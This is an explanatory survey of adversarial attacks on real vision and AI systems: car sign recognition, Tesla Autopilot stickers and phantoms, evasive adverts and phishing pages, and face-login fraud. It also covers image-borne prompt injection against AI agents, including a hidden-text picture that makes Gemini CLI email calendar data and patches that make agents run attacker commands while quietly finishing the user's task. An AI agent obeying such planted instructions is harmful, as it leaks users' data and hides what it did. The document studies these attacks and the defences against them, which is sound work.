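| Car and function | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembers a detected sign |
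|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One used the method from Eykholt's group, which had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its own paper. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had also fooled a commercial car in its original tests, but it failed on all four here. Transfer rates between research models therefore did not predict which attack would work on a given car.

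None of the three methods was open source, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. On research models, the rebuilt versions came within three percentage points of the published success rates or beat them, so bad copies are unlikely to explain the failures. They ran each combination only three times, and an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Stronger evidence comes from the 28 unsuccessful combinations taken together, which failed in all 84 runs.

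The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

### Once detected, a sign stays detected

Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars (C2, C3 and C4) keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. The team found this by parking each car, holding up a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, taking the sign away, waiting for up to a minute, and then driving the car past the spot where the sign had been. The three cars behaved as if the sign were still there.

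With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants the car to detect a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments, all independent. If stickers have a 90% chance of hiding a stop sign at each moment, the car has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never detecting it. If a false sign has only a 10% chance of being detected at each moment, the car has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of detecting it at least once. Real moments, like a plate reader's frames, are not independent, so the true gap between the two chances is smaller.

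Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car:

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{false sign} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

They divide the distance *d*, over which a model normally detects the sign, into *n* stretches. In stretch *i*, *h*ᵢ is the share of video frames in which the attack hides the sign, and *a*ᵢ is the share in which a false sign fools the model. The car travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to detect and remember a sign, so it gets *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so.

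The measure gives a much lower result than a plain average for the stickers from Eykholt's group. The stickers hid the sign from the research detector they were computed for in 56.8% of frames on average. They almost always worked from more than 20 metres away but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car would probably detect the sign at that range. For a car travelling at 30 mph that needs half a second to remember a sign, the hiding measure is about 2%. Wang and colleagues averaged over several speeds and values of *t* and got 6.6%. The results for the other two methods fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and from 87.1% to 45.1%.

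All these figures come from research models. They also depend on an assumed value of *t*, because the tests on cars showed that one second is long enough but not whether a shorter time would work. If a car needs the full second, the 2% in the example becomes 15%.

The choice of measure can also change which attack is more successful. One of the three papers describes both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. When success is counted by frames and the attacker has full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack is about three times as successful as the false-sign attack. When memory is taken into account, the false-sign attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%.

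Memory can't fully explain the failures on real cars, because all six attacks on C1, which doesn't remember signs, failed too. The slow speed of the tests may also have favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the cars on the roof had about six times as many chances to detect each sign as they would in normal traffic. By the team's formula, hiding attacks should do somewhat better on the road.

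### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues ran only hiding attacks on their four cars. Some of the same researchers later tested appearance attacks, which make a car detect a sign that isn't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or a logo but that detectors identify as a road sign. They drove two production cars of unnamed brands past the pictures, ten times for each sign and position, and cleared the car's sign memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed the fake sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning.

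This fits the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones, although the method was also newer than the ones that had failed at hiding. A false sign on a display does not show that the car would brake, and the team tested braking only in a simulator. There, its false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while older false-sign attacks never did. A detector recognised one of the older patterns only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the simulated car's decision. A single late detection would count as a success under the memory measure, even if it left the car too little time to react.

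An attacker could also put up a copy of a real sign, or knock over a stop sign to remove it. Ma and colleagues respond that a picture resembling street art arouses less suspicion and is easier to defend legally. Their survey of 121 people supports this only in part. Just 21% took the generated picture for a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one, but only 41% thought the generated picture was likely to appear in daily life.

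### Lane markings and projected pedestrians

Two earlier demonstrations changed how a car drove. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab tried to mislead the lane keeping of a Tesla Model S. They first tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the line made it vanish from the car's display, but they were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspect that Tesla had trained the model on many broken and covered lines.

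They then did the opposite and added a line. In a digital test, adding three tiny squares to a camera image made the software report a lane with high confidence. On a real road, they put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, steering itself, treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming lane. The researchers had broken into the car's computer to study its software, but placing the stickers doesn't require that access. They don't report how many times they ran the test, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

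In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues attacked advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with light instead of stickers. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, and the car braked. In another test, they inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. A second system, the Mobileye 630, gave false alerts for projected signs.

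Like the replayed video that got past Windows Hello, this attack used no computed perturbation. The model labels the pictures correctly but doesn't distinguish them from a real person or sign. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry" and let the car brake even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. Their proposed defence leaves the detector unchanged and adds four small networks that check an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms.

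### Newer driving systems

Some newer driving software replaces the separate sign reader, tracker and planner with one network that turns camera pictures directly into a path for the car. Such a network need not store a list of detected signs, so calculations based on sign memory may not apply to it. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests printable patches against several of these planners. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the patches raised the share of cases in which the planned path came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a closer analysis of one recorded drive, the patches caused more collisions but never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way.

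These tests used recordings of past drives, so the scene couldn't respond to the planner, and no driver or emergency brake could step in. *Beyond Crash* (2026) looks at a slower kind of attack, in which a vehicle in front shows changing patterns on a screen, meant to lead the car behind it to a place the attacker chose. In its physical tests, the car was a small model with a Raspberry Pi computer, and the screen was a phone.

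Results from testing one part of a driving system can overstate or understate an attack's effect on the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which a detector missed more than 70% of objects, yet the complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control, was unaffected. It also cites work by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road surface caused automated lane centring to steer out of the lane before a driver would have had time to react.

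### One weakness, different products

The weakness is general. In a digital test by Ma and colleagues, all eight research detectors mistook the generated pictures for a stop sign, in between 42% and 100% of scenes. But an attacker can exploit such errors only in some products, and sometimes only in some functions of a single car. C2's stop-sign display fails repeatably, and Wang and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer, but stickers made with the same methods failed to hide a speed limit sign from the car. If drivers are entitled to rely on the stop-sign display, C2 has a vulnerability in CERT/CC's sense. These tests found no such vulnerability in C3 or C4.

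Tesla responded differently to the software flaw and the two learned flaws that Tencent Keen Security Lab reported. According to Song's *Tencent lab publishes findings on Tesla Autopilot flaws*, the company had patched one of the three findings and said the other two were not real-world scenarios. The patched one was a conventional break-in that gave remote control of the steering. The others were the lane stickers and a picture on a television that set off the automatic wipers. Electrek reports that Tesla said the wiper finding was not "a safety or security issue". In InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company adds that the report did not qualify for its bug bounty and that it expects drivers to take over if the car fails to recognise a lane.

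Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* likewise saw a safety concern outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. The car standards would now class stickers designed to mislead a car as a cybersecurity issue. An attentive driver is a safeguard, but Sato's result suggests that the driver can react too late.

A car's exposure to these attacks also depends on other parts of its design. A map could contradict a false speed limit, but for 12 of the 13 brands that read signs, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the car combines its camera with another source. Engineers can also change the rule for remembering a sign, which changes the risk even if the model makes the same errors. If the car in the 20-moment example had to detect a sign at two moments instead of one before storing it, the false sign's chance of success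 would fall from 88% to 61%, but the chance of hiding a real sign would rise from 12% to 39%.

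## What do attackers do in practice, and what do companies defend against?

Criminals who attack vision systems mostly use simple, visible tricks that require no knowledge of the model. One study looked for computed perturbations in real illicit adverts, and another looked for them in real phishing pages. Neither found a clear case, although both could have missed some. Companies interviewed in 2020 worried more about other attacks on machine learning than about adversarial examples, and few had staff ready to make their models robust.

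### Adverts that get past filters

In older image spam, the sender puts an advert's text inside a picture, where a filter that reads only text can't find it. Senders of newer adverts also have to get the picture past an image classifier. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied pornographic adverts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese social media platforms that forbid them.

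The team collected about four million images from popular posts and built a detector to search them. The detector keeps pictures that contain text or a QR code, since an advert needs contact details. It then finds each person and checks that region separately, because an advertiser who obscures the whole picture loses the customer's interest. Finally, it runs the picture through filters from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps it if at least one fails to flag it. The search found 4,353 adverts.

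The advertisers had added noise to 48.9% of these pictures, covered part of 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%. People can easily see such changes, yet 35.6% of the adverts got past all four filters. The best single filter caught 39.7%. These rates apply only to adverts that had already got past at least one filter, so they don't measure how well the filters work on pornography in general.

An advertiser who finds an alteration that works can reuse it, which fits Goodfellow's point about errors that attackers can repeat. In one case, 251 users posted the same advert a total of 4,171 times. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 adverts were variants of a single picture.

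Yuan and colleagues also searched the adverts for small-perturbation examples, meaning pictures with almost no visible change that passed all four filters. They found none. To check that their detector wasn't overlooking such pictures, they generated 200 against Yahoo's model, whose parameters are public. Yahoo's model passed all 200, but the team's detector caught 196.

This check makes the negative result much more convincing, but gaps remain. A perturbation computed against one filter may not transfer to the other three, in which case the team would have excluded the picture. An attacker could also have used an optimiser to produce some of the visible noise. And the data come from two platforms in one country, around 2018.

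### Phishing pages with blurred logos

A phishing page imitates a known company's website to steal passwords or other data. Some security companies use image classifiers to compare screenshots of suspicious pages with the real sites of well-known brands. In July 2022 one such system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and its results were uncertain for 9,174 of them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) inspected about 4,600 of these uncertain pages by eye, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded were merely unlike the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

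Attackers most often restyled the company's name (25 of the 100 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped the picture (20). In 16 pages, they left out the name. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues saw no clear sign of a computed perturbation, but they acknowledge that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made.

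How the pages were chosen also limits the result. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind that sends analysts only pages with a middling phishing score and treats pages with a low score as harmless. An attacker who computes a perturbation tries to push the score as low as possible, so a fully successful attack would probably never have reached the analysts. The 100 pages may therefore show mainly attacks that only partly worked.

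*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) draws a different conclusion from the same data. It cites more than 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial machine learning. But the original study counted 9,174 *uncertain* pages, and only about 2% of those examined looked like possible adversarial examples. The two papers also use the term "adversarial example" differently. A page with a blurred logo fits the broad sense of the term, but not the narrower sense that requires a small perturbation.

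A phisher has to fool a person as well as the detector, which limits how crude the changes can be. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a commercial detector and found most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most recognised some pages as fake, but the best-made pages fooled most participants, including IT experts.

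### Fake camera feeds

Two people got past the face check of the Shanghai government's tax system to commit tax fraud, according to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), a record in the AI Vulnerability Database. They did not alter a picture to do so. They set up a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

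MITRE describes the same case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of that record, explains that the attackers used a virtual camera app, which feeds a prepared video to the face recognition service as if a camera were filming it live. CyberArk's team later used a USB device in a similar attack on Windows Hello.

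AVID files the fraud under "Adversarial Example", although neither record describes a perturbation. A more robust recogniser wouldn't have helped here or against the video replayed to Windows Hello.

Several other ATLAS records describe tests, not crimes. In December 2025, iProov (2025), an identity verification company, announced that ATLAS had published an attack by iProov's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them. The team had used face-swapped images to get past mobile identity checks. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* lists "Financial Harm" as the last step of an attack of this kind, but describes the harm only as something the researchers could have caused. In PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, the attacker is MITRE's red team. Counting these records as incidents would overstate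 how often criminals use these methods.

In the best-documented recent real-world incident, hackers stole a Flock licence-plate reader in September 2026 and copied its storage, without needing to fool its model.

### What missing evidence can show

In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The database doesn't cover all cyberattacks, so these results neither refute nor support the forecast.

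An attack appears in such a database only if the victim notices it, traces it to the model and tells someone. Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition* points out that a successful fake feed looks like an ordinary verified user. The organisation may find out only when the account does something odd, such as an unusual bank transaction. As a hypothetical example, if victims noticed 20% of attacks, identified the cause of 20% of those, and made 10% of the identified cases public, there would be 250 attacks for every public record.

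The two searches of raw data are better evidence because they don't depend on victims' reports, and the one with a control test is the stronger of the two. They make it likely that computed small perturbations were rare in those adverts, but they are much weaker evidence about face login or attacks since 2022. They also show why attackers might not bother with such perturbations, since a phisher gains little from a harder method as long as a blurred logo gets a page past the detector. That could change if companies learned to stop the simple tricks.

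An attacker can also optimise without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Someone could do the same with images, and the result might look like ordinary noise.

### Does a computed attack still take an expert?

Gilmer and colleagues' stop-sign argument rested partly on the expertise needed to compute an alteration. A 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed gives some idea of the effort involved. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a score for every attempt. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages.

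The contest's winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team used 9,982, probably with a mostly automated attack. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries. By that measure the winning attack took the least effort in this contest, though it may have taken the most working time.

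AI agents can now do some of this expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, preprint, March 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences for image classifiers on their own. An agent receives a description of the defence and its code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers, narrowed these to 211 distinct defences with public code, and could run the code from 46 papers. This gave them 51 "real-world" implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

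| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures in the table come from the version published in July 2025. The best agent in the preprint broke 21% of the real-world defences, so the record rose by 16 percentage points in about four months. The gap between the two columns suggests that untidy research code was still a serious obstacle. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 figures are probably well below what current models can do.

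The test has several limits. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the models may have learned from those papers, although the preprint reports that giving an agent the relevant paper hardly helped. The researchers who ran the test also simplified some defences and may have set some up badly, so breaking one here doesn't prove that the original is weak. The agents also had the full code, which a thief attacking a phone's face login normally lacks.

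In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. They started from a library of more than 30 published methods for attacking language models, tested their own variants and built on the results. Against one safety filter, their best algorithm succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from combining and tuning known methods, and agents without the library did much worse. The targets were language models whose parameters the attacker could use, so the numbers don't apply to cameras. But the results suggest that attackers can now benefit from the research literature without understanding it.

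Defenders can use the same tools. *Claudini* proposes these automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses agents to check the security of medical models, although its main gradient-based test is the fast gradient sign method, a weak one-step attack.

The skill barrier has therefore fallen most for people who already have a model's code or a close substitute. A coding agent doesn't give an attacker the parameters of a phone's model or a place to put up a sign. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the main cost of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable trace, rather than computing the adversarial example. If he is right, coding agents could help attackers more by making such tools cheap to build than by finding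 better perturbations.

For some attacks, a buyer may not need an agent either. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023), a talk on the security of 18 Android face-recognition toolkits, mentions hacking kits for sale.

### What companies worry about

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the interviewees worried most about poisoned training data, possibly because of the well-known incident involving the chatbot Tay. They were also concerned about privacy breaches and stolen models, but gave little attention to physical adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reports that only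 six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Later studies found similar attitudes. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners in 2021 and found low security awareness. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), they attributed this to companies putting functionality before security. Bieringer and colleagues heard of rudimentary attacks in 15 interviews with practitioners. Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, concluded from a questionnaire that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. All of these studies rely on practitioners' accounts, so, like the incident databases, they miss attacks that go unnoticed or undisclosed.

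A company can reasonably give adversarial examples a low priority. Berlin asked why Sophos should put them first when many attacks that are more common already get past its detection. Academic priorities are different. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their tests, but only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

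Facebook's defence against spam shows how a company can limit the damage from a fooled classifier. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, a post has to pass four layers. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, for example with a nudity detector. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped the post, which makes it hard to learn from repeated attempts.

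By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that Yuan and colleagues had identified behind the adverts on its platform, while 399 of the 472 they had identified on Weibo were still active. A ban stops an advertiser from posting through that account even if the image filter never improves, but the advertiser can switch to a new or stolen one.

### Who acts when the problem is called security

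A company that treats an adversarial example as a security problem can send the report to its incident responders, who have procedures for disclosure and repair. If the company sees it as a model quality problem instead, the report goes to the engineers who train the model, and they may simply add the picture to the next training set. According to *Comparative Insights*, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders in the 2020 interviews lacked the skills to secure these systems.

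Outsiders who find an adversarial example often have no clear place to report it. Judging by the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues examined, only about one AI vendor in seven explicitly accepts such reports. Vendors that accept a report may not pay for it, since bug-bounty programmes set their own rules.

Tesla said that the lane-sticker report didn't qualify for its bug bounty, while Microsoft accepted the infrared replay against Windows Hello as a vulnerability and released an update. The label "vulnerability" may not fully explain the different responses, because the products also differ. Face login exists to keep strangers out, whereas Tesla relies on the driver to step in. Microsoft also had a fix that didn't depend on a more robust recogniser.

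The practitioner studies measured awareness, worries and staffing, but none compared how a company handles the same failure under two names, so they can't show that the label changes who acts. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* recommends that companies separate security from robustness, because robust training is expensive and raises the error rate on ordinary inputs. It argues that most companies would do better to start with the infrastructure around the model. This advice is based on the drawbacks of robust training, and the effect of the separation was not measured. Researchers could test that effect by sending the same finding to many vendors, describing it to half as a vulnerability and to the other half as a model error, and recording who replies and what gets fixed.

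Some companies already treat the same failure as both a security vulnerability and a robustness limitation. In the phishing detection system that Draganovic and colleagues describe, a security analyst reviews each page that the model classifies with low confidence and decides whether it is malicious. The company then uses the reviewed pages to improve the detector.

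## What changes when an image can give instructions to an AI agent?

A face login or a plate reader turns an image into a decision, and fixed program logic acts on that decision. In an AI agent, the model chooses the actions and carries them out with the user's permissions. Many agents work from screenshots, so anyone who controls part of the screen, such as an advertiser or the author of a post, can show the model an image. If the agent follows an instruction in that image, it may send the user's files to a stranger.

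### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and predicts the next token from those before it. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. Typically, an encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes lists of numbers that describe them. An adapter can then convert these lists into a form compatible with the language model's tokens (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*). The model processes the converted picture together with the user's text, and both affect what it writes next.

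These models can also read text in pictures, which users need for scanned letters and web pages, so a sentence in a photograph can influence the output much as a typed one does. *SnapGuard* (2026) distinguishes these written instructions from a second kind of attack on screenshot-based agents, in which the attacker computes a perturbation that contains no readable text.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system processes, so that the system follows them as if its user or developer had given them. Unlike misclassification, it can happen even when the model reads the image perfectly. For example, a model may correctly read the words "email the calendar to this address" in a picture and then wrongly act on them.

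Ordinary adversarial errors still occur. Fox and colleagues used projected gradient descent to make two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, answer questions about pictures incorrectly. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack.

### A picture that leaked a calendar

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several products already in use. In the most serious case, a user gives Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, a harmless-looking picture from a stranger. The system shrinks the picture before the model receives it, and the smaller version contains text that people can't see in the original. The model follows the instructions in this text and uses Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

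The attack depends on three weaknesses, and the first is in the resizing. A program that keeps every tenth pixel is easy to exploit, but Trail of Bits showed that smoother methods are exploitable too. Bicubic resizing computes each new pixel from 16 old ones with unequal weights. When a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, one common version of the formula gives the four middle pixels of each 4×4 block a combined weight of about 1.27 and the other twelve a combined weight of about −0.27. A quarter of the original pixels therefore largely determines what the model receives.

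Averaging the whole block would give all 16 pixels equal weight, but Trail of Bits advises against relying on the safest scaling method, because attacks aren't limited to the three methods it studied. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. Gemini CLI showed no preview. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, which displayed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one.

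The second weakness was the Zapier connection's default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user. A confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the email, even with the same picture and the same model.

The third is the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in a picture. It comes from training, so no setting removes it.

Trail of Bits also succeeded against Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. It first had to work out how each product resized images, and it reports no success rates. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) describes later research in which a harmless-looking picture could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

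### Patterns computed against an agent

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, used perturbations instead of text. In simplified form, they solved

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(p,\; q(s+\delta)),\; y\big)$$

where *s* is the screenshot, *p* is all the text the model receives and *q* is the resizing step. An attacker who wants one specific wrong label solves almost the same problem. Here *y* is a short program that the attacker wants the model to write, and the perturbation *δ* has to stay inside one patch, about a seventh of the screen. The patch could be part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post.

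The team tested this on a Windows agent that used Llama 3.2 Vision. One target program overloaded the computer's memory and another opened a pornographic website. A patch computed for a single screen never worked on a different one. Patches computed over 12 user requests and 12 screens worked on new requests and screens every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose more randomly. But a patch that worked on three Llama models was not effective on a fourth Llama model. An attacker therefore needs the parameters of the model in the victim's agent, and the developers of many leading models keep those parameters secret.

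An attack can fail even after the model writes the attacker's command. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 600 cases on five open models, using patches computed for each model. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases, and the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%. In 20.3%, the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a private key copied or a service stopped. One model wrote the command every time but never caused the intended effect, while another caused it in 55.8% of cases.

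The agent's software may not be the only cause of the first drop. Liu and colleagues describe the 84.5% as an offline measure, but the agents saw the patches on live web pages, where rendering and compression can damage them. Other conditions favoured the attacker, since every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands. Moving a patch could also stop it from working. In a separate test, a patch worked in 11 of 12 tries at its original position and in none of 96 tries at eight other positions.

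In one successful attack, the agent copied a file to the attacker's folder and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only that the program was installed would not have noticed the attack.

Attackers have a better reason to be subtle with instructions in an image than with an altered stop sign, because few people would upload a picture containing a visible request for their calendar. But Gilmer and colleagues' objection to the limit *ε* still applies, because the attacker chooses the picture. If an agent works unattended, the attacker may not need to hide the instructions. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on phone screens with instructions planted in user-generated content. All five were vulnerable, and how realistic the content looked did not predict whether an attack succeeded.

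### How often injection works on leading models

Most published injection rates for leading models come from Anthropic. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent (coding, tool use, computer use and browsing), OpenAI for one and Google for none.

An agent that works through the screen is usually easier to attack than one that writes code. According to another VentureBeat report, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. On a screen-based system without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others.

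Later models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, measured on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

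The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in screen-based tasks, which are the closest to injection through images, 0.3% in coding, and zero in tool use.

These rates depend on which attacks the testers try, as robust accuracy does. In July 2026 The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The test setup had changed too, but the newer attacks are the most likely reason for the increase. Gray Swan also uses a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on several models, so an attack designed specifically for Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

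The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own products. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

### No boundary between data and instructions

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection through web forms. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database can then search for that text or store it, but never runs it as a command.

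In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that nothing in a language model's design separates data from instructions, because the model only predicts the next token from everything it has received. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. A scanned CV poses the same problem, because the model processes the image along with the recruiter's request.

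Developers can label outside content as data, or train a model to prioritise its real instructions. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but thinks they may never stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can always reword the instruction.

This argument is about guarantees, so it still holds as attack success rates fall. A correctly written parameterised query prevents injection whatever the visitor types, while a model with a 1% failure rate still fails against some attacks. Attackers can also easily repeat a successful attack, and Anthropic points out that they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

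A stricter separation would also make agents less useful. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the guide on a web page, the agent has to act on instructions that a stranger wrote. The agent needs the screen to do its work, as a plate reader needs its lens, so the operator can't simply close that entry point.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the agent in its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained a model to search for attacks, and it found one in which a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on such attacks, a form of adversarial training, and released the new version to all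 users.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Because David C considers language models "inherently confusable", he advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do. They should assume that an attacker who gets an instruction into the model can use every tool the model can call, and they should restrict those tools with ordinary program code, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

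One rule David C recommends is that a model processing someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. An agent could then describe a stranger's picture but couldn't open the user's calendar or send email while doing so. The attack on Gemini CLI would fail even if the model followed the hidden text. The drawback is that the rule would also stop an agent from reading a customer's email and then looking up the order in a private database. He accepts that some risk will remain and says a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate it.

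Trail of Bits recommends requiring explicit confirmation from the user before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before some actions, such as purchases and emails. The company advises users to check these requests carefully, give the agent narrow tasks, and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Confirmation works only if people read the requests, and they may stop reading them if an agent asks too often.

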